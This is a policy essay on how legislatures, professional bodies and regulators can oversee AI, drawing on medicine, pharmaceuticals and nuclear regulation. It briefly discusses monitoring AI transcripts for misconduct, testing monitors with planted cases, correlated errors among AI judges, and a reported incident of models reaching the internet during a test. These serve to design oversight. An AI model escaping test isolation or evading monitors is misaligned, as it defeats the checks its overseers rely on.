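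Members of existing committees have a lot to lose from a new AI panel, which would either take some of their work or repeat it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) lists the Senate Commerce Committee as overseeing interstate commerce, science and technology policy, the Federal Trade Commission, and the agency that houses the government's AI testers. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Representative Lofgren's office, reports that House Democrats created a party commission on AI in December 2025 and made senior members of two existing committees its co-chairs. This avoided the conflict, but a party commission can't issue subpoenas.

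Van Hollen also ran for Senate majority leader but lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests he may leave most of the work to them. However, Schumer and Van Hollen both said after the vote that they were ready to work together.

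Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Unusually, that committee could write legislation, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members became experts, but also some of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

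The best arrangement is probably a joint committee that can compel evidence and has its own technical staff, while the existing committees keep the power to write most bills. Members of the existing committees would then find the joint committee less threatening, and they could still investigate if it became too friendly with AI companies. They can also investigate before it is set up. LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation of the Hugging Face attack through an existing subcommittee and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

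In the meantime, California has enacted SB 813, the previously stalled bill on private certifiers. According to LaCasse, a state agency must designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and a second law requires a register of AI auditors by 2029.

### Laws that expire

An expiry date can force a busy legislature to look at a law again. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, but only for five years at a time. It has renewed the law six times and has used renewals to make other changes. The 2007 renewal, for example, added a requirement to search patients' health records for side effects.

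The deadline also gives companies influence. They negotiate the terms with the FDA before each renewal, and if Congress rejected those terms and let the fees lapse, the agency might have to dismiss many of its reviewers.

Oversight can also end because legislators fail to renew it in time. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, which was enough to let the law expire. The department lost its authority to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites and to check whether their workers had known links to terrorism. Two years later Congress still had not restored it.

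Legislators can put an expiry date on permission to use a high-risk AI system rather than on the regulator's powers. Companies gain from every delay if the powers to inspect them are about to lapse, but a deployer whose own permission is about to lapse has a reason to provide evidence on time. A parliament could let a welfare agency use its system for four years at a time and renew the permission only after reading a public audit, while the regulator's powers continued indefinitely. The agency would still need a fallback in case parliament refused to renew.

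The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend certain parts of it for five years at a time. This authority renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, so they have a regular chance to end it but do not need to vote to keep it.

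## Professional bodies and licensed individuals

Parliaments, courts and regulators mostly deal with organisations, but a professional body can stop an individual member from practising, whoever employs her.

Medicine is the clearest example. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) has controlled entry to the profession since 1858 by keeping the register of doctors. Its standards require doctors to act promptly if they think patients are in serious danger, even if the hospital's managers would prefer silence. The GMC checks periodically that doctors are still fit to practise, and a tribunal can suspend them or strike them off. A doctor whose hospital dismisses her can apply to another hospital, but one who has been struck off can't work as a doctor anywhere in the country. The welfare agency's caseworkers have no such body to support them if a manager tells them to approve the system's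 refusals unread.

### Revalidation after Bristol and Shipman

For most of the GMC's history, doctors could practise from qualification to retirement without another routine check. *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* traces the introduction of regular checks to two scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, surgeons kept operating on babies' hearts despite poor results. A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more infants died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients. A court had convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to get drugs for himself, but the GMC had only given him a warning.

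The GMC voted in 1999 to check doctors' competence regularly. Its first plan relied on paperwork from annual peer reviews. Dame Janet Smith, who chaired the Shipman Inquiry, rejected it for lacking standards and objectivity, according to *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license*. A revised scheme, called revalidation, began in 2012.

Doctors in the UK discuss a portfolio of evidence with an appraiser every year. According to *The Evolving Purposes of Medical Revalidation in the United Kingdom*, the portfolio covers their continuing education, feedback from colleagues and patients, work to improve quality, and significant events. A "responsible officer", a senior doctor at the organisation where they work, reviews this evidence along with other information about their practice. *Policing the profession?* explains that, usually every five years, the officer recommends renewing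 the licence or deferring the decision, or reports that the doctor is not taking part. The General Medical Council (GMC) then decides.

The GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* summarises a three-year study that used data on almost 281,000 doctors and surveys with more than 85,000 participants. More doctors now have annual appraisals, which identify and resolve some concerns, particularly about health and the workplace. But the researchers found no statistical evidence that employers were referring fewer doctors to the GMC because they caught problems earlier. Locums, who fill temporary posts, had less consistent access to appraisal.

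Pulse reports that in one of the surveys, 42% of doctors said they had changed their practice after their latest appraisal, but fewer than half thought appraisal was an effective way to improve it. Only 16% of those invited replied, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016), so doctors as a whole may think differently. *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* notes that the health department had estimated the cost at £97 million a year.

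Revalidation might not have stopped Shipman. Many of his patients liked him, and he would have assembled much of his own portfolio. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised suspicion years before his arrest. If a profession ever licenses people to approve AI systems, it should check how those systems perform after approval, as well as whether the licence holders took courses.

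### Slow and lenient discipline

Professional bodies often act late or not at all. In 2011 the American consumer group Public Citizen examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their right to treat patients there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Hospitals rarely restrict or remove this right over something trivial, though some of these doctors may have deserved no further penalty.

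A Cleveland lawyer's case shows how long discipline can take even when the facts are simple. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four cases that an AI system had invented. A federal judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026 for citing the invented cases and for neglecting other clients, including one whose dispute went back to 2020.

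### A named person for every batch

European medicines law makes one individual answerable for each batch of a product. Article 48 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every manufacturer to have at least one "Qualified Person" permanently available. A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and practical experience of testing medicines. The company can't sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified that it meets the terms of the medicine's authorisation and the rules of good manufacturing practice.

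The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires the Qualified Person to ensure personally that the manufacturer's licence permits certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that a register records the certification. She may delegate another 21 tasks, such as checking that the records are complete and that every change to the process has been assessed, but she must know that her reliance on other people is justified. Until she signs, the batch stays in the factory or in quarantine elsewhere, with physical or electronic barriers to prevent early release. Inspectors can consult the register for at least five years.

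The Qualified Person's signature certifies only that a batch was made and checked as required. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains responsible for whether the medicine is safe and effective. A Qualified Person would have had little basis for refusing a batch of Vioxx that matched its approved specification, even though the drug was causing heart attacks.

The European Union's new medicines law keeps the role of Qualified Person. It enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the law moves the conditions for becoming a Qualified Person into an annex but does not really ease them.

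### What someone would sign for an AI release

The AI counterpart of a batch is a release, meaning one version of a model with its system prompt, filters and tools. A certificate for a release could contain five statements.

| Statement | Evidence the signatory needs |
|---|---|
| Customers will get the same version that the testers examined | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights, prompts, filters and tool permissions |
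| The required tests are complete, and the results meet limits set beforehand | Raw results, including failed and abandoned runs, and a sample of tests that she has rerun |
| Someone has assessed every change since the last certificate | The change log and the approved change control plan |
| No open incident or warning undermines the results | Incident reports, monitoring alerts and written objections from staff |
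| The provider can withdraw the release | A list of hosts and a recent rehearsal of the withdrawal |

A licensed individual who signs the certificate for a frontier model should not have to certify that the model is safe. A chemist can check a tablet against its specification, but no comparable specification exists for a frontier model. The certificate should instead list the dangers that nobody tested for. The signer cannot sign every small edit to a prompt, so one certificate should cover all the changes that an approved plan allows.

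A release certificate would not have prevented the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which happened during a test. Developers therefore need a similar signed certificate before they run dangerous tests or let staff use a new model. At OpenAI, the signatory would have had to confirm that the test machines were isolated. The team that noticed models reaching the internet in May could have told the signatory, who could then have withdrawn the certificate.

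Licensing works as a check only if a licensed professional is able to refuse to sign a false certificate. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year with a licence, could earn $150,000 without one, and has 20 years left to work. Losing the licence would cost her $3 million. If a false certificate has a one in ten chance of being discovered, signing one has an expected cost of $300,000. If the company dismissed her for refusing, she might spend six months without work and lose $150,000, so refusing is cheaper. But if the company could also cancel $2 million of her shares when it dismissed her, signing would be much cheaper.

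The signatory's pay should not include shares that the company can cancel, or a bonus for releasing on time. Dismissing her should require the consent of independent board members and a notice to the regulator. The register should record refusals and the reasons for them, so that a company can't take the same release to a second signatory who doesn't know about the first one's objections.

### Lawyers and doctors who use AI

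Professions already govern how their members use AI, and most of the disciplinary cases have involved lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended the immigration lawyer Mike Sethi for six months over AI hallucinations (invented material presented as fact) in a brief and false statements about his use of AI. Less than a month later, on 1 July, the Board of Immigration Appeals barred him from the immigration courts as well (*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026). Once one authority has established the facts, others can therefore discipline the same person quickly.

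Courts and tribunals in several countries have acted against lawyers over their use of AI. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) describes what may be the first Canadian suspension partly over AI use. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that the tribunal banned a lawyer in September who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and he was fined and referred to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

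These lawyers got into trouble for failing to check AI output, and several for lying about it, rather than for using AI. Requiring lawyers to check is fair because they can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and it is enforceable because judges and opponents can do the same.

Doctors have similar guidance, but AI output is harder for them to check. The GMC tells them they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing bodies, advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. But a radiologist can't look up whether a shadow is a tumour, and she can't tell from one scan that the software misses more cancers in younger women. If her profession holds her responsible for every such error, it repeats the mistake that Green found in government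 policies on human oversight.

Professional bodies could forbid their members to rely on a diagnostic system unless its provider discloses the version, the error rates for different groups of patients, and every significant change. Providers would find such a rule harder to ignore than one radiologist's questions, because they could lose all their customers.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

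The other route is to make AI development or auditing a licensed profession. Voluntary certificates already exist. IAPP, a privacy association, tests knowledge of AI laws, risks and governance for its AI Governance Professional certificate. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers an AI audit certificate to people who already hold certain audit or accounting qualifications. Its exam covers governance, the operation of AI systems and audit techniques. Both certificates may be useful to a bank that is hiring, but neither requires candidates to find a hidden fault in a real model, and people who lose their certificate can keep doing the same work.

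A licence for auditors should include a practical test. It could be based on Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which teams had three days to discover a model's hidden objective. Examiners could plant a different flaw in a model each year and see which candidates find it.

There is a good case against licensing everyone who develops AI. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed licences for software engineers as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The knowledge needed for frontier AI is even less settled, so an exam might reward methods that researchers had already abandoned. A White House report in 2015 found that most research showed no gain in quality or safety from stricter licensing, while prices rose. Licences also keep people out, and the leading developers would probably help to write the exam and could make it hardest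 for newcomers.

Responsibility is also difficult to assign when hundreds of people and many AI agents work on one model, and the agents hold no licence that could be revoked. The Qualified Person is a partial solution, because she signs for work done mostly by others and Annex 16 requires her to prove that she had grounds to rely on it.

American engineers have tried licensing software work. Ten state licensing boards supported an exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and NCEES, the council that runs engineering licence exams, introduced it in 2013. Its first five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam, according to NSPE (2018), a society of licensed engineers. NCEES ended the software exam after April 2019.

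This is weak evidence that examiners can't test software skills, although critics of licensing can cite it as a failure. Few people will take a difficult exam that they don't need for their job, and an NCEES official told NSPE that it is hard to attract candidates if the boards don't regulate the work. IEEE-USA adds that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent software engineers had no preparation.

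The best compromise is to require licences only for people who sign off on releases of frontier models and high-risk systems or lead audits of them. This would involve far fewer people than licensing every developer, and researchers could keep working without permission. Audit firms would still need accreditation.

### Protection for people who speak up

A professional duty is of limited use if following it ends a person's career. In 1990, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin began raising concerns about babies' deaths at Bristol, but the surgeons continued operating for years. He eventually left for a job in Australia.

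AI companies can also discourage warnings through the valuable shares their employees hold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the Act. It also protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk, even where no law has been broken. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test safety. The state can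 fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the employee's own lawsuit is the stronger deterrent. In that lawsuit, once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the statute (as reproduced by FindLaw) requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The same section protects disclosing a danger but does not mention refusing to approve a release. California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A better law would protect the refusal itself. Under current law, a signatory should give a manager her reasons in writing, since this counts as a disclosure if the danger is great enough.

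In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, report that a version proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill would cover contractors.

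The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no rule. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who report to the AI Office should hear within three months what it has done, or within six in exceptional cases. A developer could release and replace a model in that time, unless a signatory had the right to withhold her certificate while the office investigated.

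## What keeps an oversight body independent and competent

A regulator may fail to act on an engineer's report of a danger if the government has just dismissed the regulator's head, if it has no money to investigate, or if nobody on its staff can understand the report. An independent body can publish a finding that ministers or companies dislike and still do its job the following year. That ability depends on its legal basis, the rules for removing its leaders, its funding and its staff's expertise.

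### Pledges, orders and statutes

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

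Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, leaves independent regulators out of its definition of "agency", so he could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act on AI.

The British and American AI institutes kept working, but their governments changed their remits. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, although it also tests American models. Neither change needed a legislative vote, because no statute had set the institutes' purposes.

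A voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord is weaker still, since a company can abandon it at any time. Statutes take longer to undo. Even the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules took eight months to become law. But a court can strike down part of a statute, as one did in the case of the FTC's commissioners.

### Who can dismiss a regulator

A fixed term lets a regulator's leader stay in office when the government changes. Removal for cause means the government can dismiss the leader during that term only for a reason listed in the law. The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

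In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that executive power belongs to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC. It counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive power. A federal AI regulator would need most of these powers, so Congress probably can't protect its leaders from dismissal.

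The Federal Reserve is at least one exception. On the same day, the court voted five to four against letting Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor, because it did not regard the Federal Reserve as exercising executive power (DLA Piper, 2026). Lawyers disagree about other agencies. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes one law professor who says that no legal doctrine now protects members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Another points out that the court did not explicitly end their protection.

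In January 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission unanimously rejected a Trump administration plan to support coal and nuclear plants, although Trump had appointed four of its five members. They may simply have thought the plan was bad, but the law protected them from being fired for saying so. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues she strongly doubted that regulators would defy a president like this again.

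European law still protects some regulators. Hungary cut short its data-protection commissioner's six-year term at the end of 2011 by replacing his office with a new authority. In April 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this violated the independence EU law guarantees. The commissioner's successor stayed in office, however, so the ruling mainly helped future regulators.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission under pressure

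President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran through 2029, in June 2025. No president had fired a commissioner since the agency's creation in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the dismissal email gave no reason, and that a White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, warned that arbitrary dismissals could delay new ones by making regulation less certain.

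Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025). It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also requires the agency to cut staff and, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, to propose new regulations within nine months and finish them within 18 months, by late November 2026.

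The work is behind schedule but very broad. It includes 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to the letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. A July proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change.

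Some of these reforms may be sensible, and accident data can't yet show otherwise. In June, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising electricity demand requires faster licensing (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). But outsiders can't tell whether the remaining commissioners agree with the reforms or fear being dismissed as Hanson was, so dismissal at will damages a regulator's credibility even when its decisions are right.

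Internal records could help settle the question. In the September letter, the senior Democrats on two spending subcommittees asked for every formal objection by NRC staff, the managers' replies and the commissioners' votes. Their party will control both chambers from January, so they may be able to compel an answer.

Congress can also protect a regulator without restricting the president's power to dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, and the president dismissed the two members from outside his party, the remaining three could not relax any rules, but they also could not order a dangerous model off the market. Congress should therefore require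 four votes to weaken a standard or close an investigation, but only a simple majority to issue an urgent order.

Another option is to separate investigation from enforcement. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished gathering information from executing the law. An AI investigator could belong to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only through Congress. The investigator would have the power to obtain information and assess it, while an agency under the president would issue the orders.

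### Who pays the regulator

A government can also weaken a regulator by cutting its budget, as Congress did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Source of money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Elected legislators decide openly how much to spend | They can punish an unwelcome finding the next year |
| Levy on the whole industry | Income doesn't depend on any one decision | In an industry with few companies, each large payer may gain influence |
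| Fee for each review | Money grows with the workload | The regulator needs applicants, who expect speed in return |

The best evidence on fees comes from American drug regulation. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Approvals were already getting faster before the fees, but Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the fees accelerated the trend.

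The effect on safety is harder to establish. The GAO found that about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main result.

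This suggests the deadline is more dangerous than the fee. A reviewer who finds a worrying result in the last week has to choose between approving the drug and missing a target that her agency's funding depends on. Until 2002, Congress also made the imbalance worse by letting the FDA spend the fees only on reviews before approval, not on monitoring drugs already on sale.

The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* enforces the NRC's deadlines by capping how much it can recover in hourly fees. Suppose the agency charges $300 an hour and the cap for one reactor covers 50,000 hours. If its engineers find a fault that takes another 10,000 hours to resolve, the NRC has to find $3 million elsewhere, so it would save money by not looking for the fault.

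An AI regulator should get most of its money from a levy that the legislature sets for several years at a time and that doesn't depend on how quickly the regulator approves anything. Legislators should still publish and debate the budget, since a regulator with guaranteed money can become wasteful.

### Expertise and the revolving door

Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $197,000 a year, while frontier developers advertise research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares. A regulator bound by that limit can't match those salaries, but it can offer work that no company can, such as comparing unreleased models from several developers. Legislators can also exempt it from ordinary pay limits, as Congress did for the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002.

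Regulators also need to know which skills they lack. In *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), the GAO recommended that the NRC improve how it assesses its workforce needs. The agency expects many more applications for advanced reactors, and if it cuts staff before assessing those needs, it risks losing the people it will need most.

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024, had been a researcher at OpenAI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, because the knowledge is concentrated there.

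Research on regulators who leave for private firms gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. An AI regulator should therefore hire from developers but require new staff to sell their shares and stay off their former employer's cases. A paid waiting period before they join a company they have regulated would reduce the temptation to please it.

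Expertise can also fade among people who stay. According to the World Economic Forum article, people learn to judge work by doing it, so an overseer who hands the work to AI gradually becomes a worse judge of the result. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

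Pilots practise flying without the autopilot to keep their manual skills. An AI regulator could similarly have its inspectors examine some cases each month entirely by hand, then compare their findings with those of colleagues who used the usual software.

### Must overseers understand what they oversee?

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can delegate to a central bank, for example, because legislators can follow its reasoning, assess its results and take the power back. If one side became vastly more capable, checks that look independent could fail together, because courts, legislators and the public all rely on the same capacity to understand what they are judging.

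Rost's case is a hypothetical superintelligence with authority to govern, which is very different from a welfare agency's software, but the argument still applies to some present systems. If a developer's model writes a safety case too long and technical for any official to follow, and a regulator and a court both rely on the developer's explanation of it, the two together provide only one check.

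One reply is that an overseer can judge a system's results without understanding how it produces them, as when an outsider counts the welfare agency's wrong refusals. Rost considers a similar idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that people can accept an authority on its record, but notes that they must be able to assess that record themselves. Judging by results works well when mistakes are visible and can be corrected. It is much less reassuring when a model behaves well under test but might behave differently in use, or when a failure could happen only once.

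### Using AI to oversee AI

Overseers can also use AI tools, and some jobs practically require them. No inspectorate could read by hand the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its security incidents.

Suppose a regulator has a million transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes per transcript, one inspector could check every flagged transcript in about 21 weeks, while reading all million would take 40 years.

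The ten cases the tool missed are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to read about 256,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the tool passed to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It takes less work to plant known examples of misconduct and count how many the tool catches. If it catches all of 300 planted cases, the regulator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like those. Real cases may be subtler, so people outside the team that runs the tool should design the planted cases and keep changing them.

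A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two tools that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same cases. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A regulator should therefore avoid checking a developer's system with a tool built on one of that developer's models. It should also record the exact version of each tool it uses, retest the tool after every update, and have a person verify the evidence before it penalises anyone.

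### Recognising regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator may side with a company because the company is right, though people often allege capture in such cases. If the AI Office decided that the AI Act's research exemption covers OpenAI's July tests, it would be accepting an argument with real support in the text.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. The patent study comes close to meeting this standard because it compares how the same examiners treated future employers and other firms. The NRC's recent changes are not clear evidence of capture by this standard. Reactor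 owners may gain from fewer inspections, but much of the pressure came from the president, and a claim of capture would need evidence of the industry's role.

A regulator can make capture easier to detect by publishing records of its meetings with companies, its staff's draft findings and its reasons for changing them. If the AI Office's technical staff recommended restricting a model and their managers overruled them after meeting the provider, outsiders could see the sequence of events and question the decision.

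### The democratic objection

Independence has a serious drawback. If voters elect a president who promises to change how the government regulates AI, officials whom neither the president nor voters can dismiss may block the change. The *Slaughter* majority argued that people know whom to blame when one elected person is in charge, and that regulators protected from the president often end up answering to Congress instead of being free of politics.

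Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that accountability to the president is one value among several, alongside stability and impartiality. Under the old protections, a president could still dismiss commissioners for neglect or misconduct. The president also chose the chair and influenced the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed visibly from one administration to the next. Courts could also overturn the FTC's decisions.

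Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. A president who controls every agency can use several of them against a business he dislikes, and Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take back any of the agencies' powers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern for AI companies, whatever one thinks of either side.

The objection is much stronger against independent policymaking than against independent fact-finding. Voters should be able to decide, through the people they elect, how much risk from AI is acceptable, but they gain nothing if an official changes a test result to keep her job. Congress could require an AI regulator to publish its technical findings before the president or his appointees act on them. The president could still keep a model on sale against the regulator's advice, but he would have to sign the decision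 himself and give his reasons.

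## Passing authority to successor institutions and later generations

Legislators can abolish or merge a regulator even if its leaders are well protected and its staff is capable. Its orders, files and expertise then survive only if another body can take them over.

Suppose a government merges the welfare regulator into a new AI authority. The authority needs the old regulator's legal powers, or the welfare agency can ignore it. It needs the open cases, including any order that refusals of people with irregular working hours go to a caseworker. It also needs staff who remember why the regulator chose that remedy, and records that current software can open. It needs technical access, such as accounts for testing the system and the keys that decrypt sealed evidence. Finally, it needs recognition, so that courts accept its inspectors' evidence and regulators abroad answer its letters.

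### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a growing number of critics in the 1960s called the AEC's safety rules too weak, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for the two roles. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

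The handover was quick because much of the new regulator already existed. The commission had put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961. About 1,970 of them moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while 6,320 other employees went to a new energy research agency. The NRC's *Subpart A—Introduction* confirms that the Act transferred all licensing and related regulatory functions, along with the panel that hears licensing disputes. Existing licences stayed in force and pending cases continued. According to the NRC (2014), Congress also provided for five commissioners with bipartisan appointments, a research office and a substantial research budget.

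The regulator lost the national laboratories to the research agency, so it had to commission many of its safety experiments from the side that promoted nuclear power. Old attitudes were a more serious problem. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission concluded in 1979 that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Staff bring their habits as well as their knowledge, so the successor to a discredited regulator should hire some outsiders and reopen a sample of old decisions.

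### From Euratom to a British inspectorate

The UK had the opposite problem, because the experienced staff stayed with the old institution. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, had checked Britain's civil nuclear material since 1973. In January 2017 the British government announced that it would leave Euratom along with the European Union. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already regulated safety and security at British sites, but it did not run the system that accounted for nuclear material.

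In June 2018, Parliament passed the necessary law and the UK signed new agreements with the IAEA. The government also negotiated agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to keep nuclear trade going. The ONR recruited and trained inspectors and built a computer system to receive the operators' accounts. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain took over Euratom's monitoring equipment at British sites and paid for it.

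All this took nearly four years, longer than the government had planned. In 2017 an ONR official told members of parliament that the office could not match Euratom's standards by March 2019, the original leaving date. Political delays and a transition period then gave it another 21 months.

Britain lost most of the Euratom inspectors' familiarity with its plants. It also lost an overseer that its own government could not instruct or reorganise. The IAEA still inspects selected British facilities, but a British regulator now does the routine checks.

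### From a club of regulators to an agency

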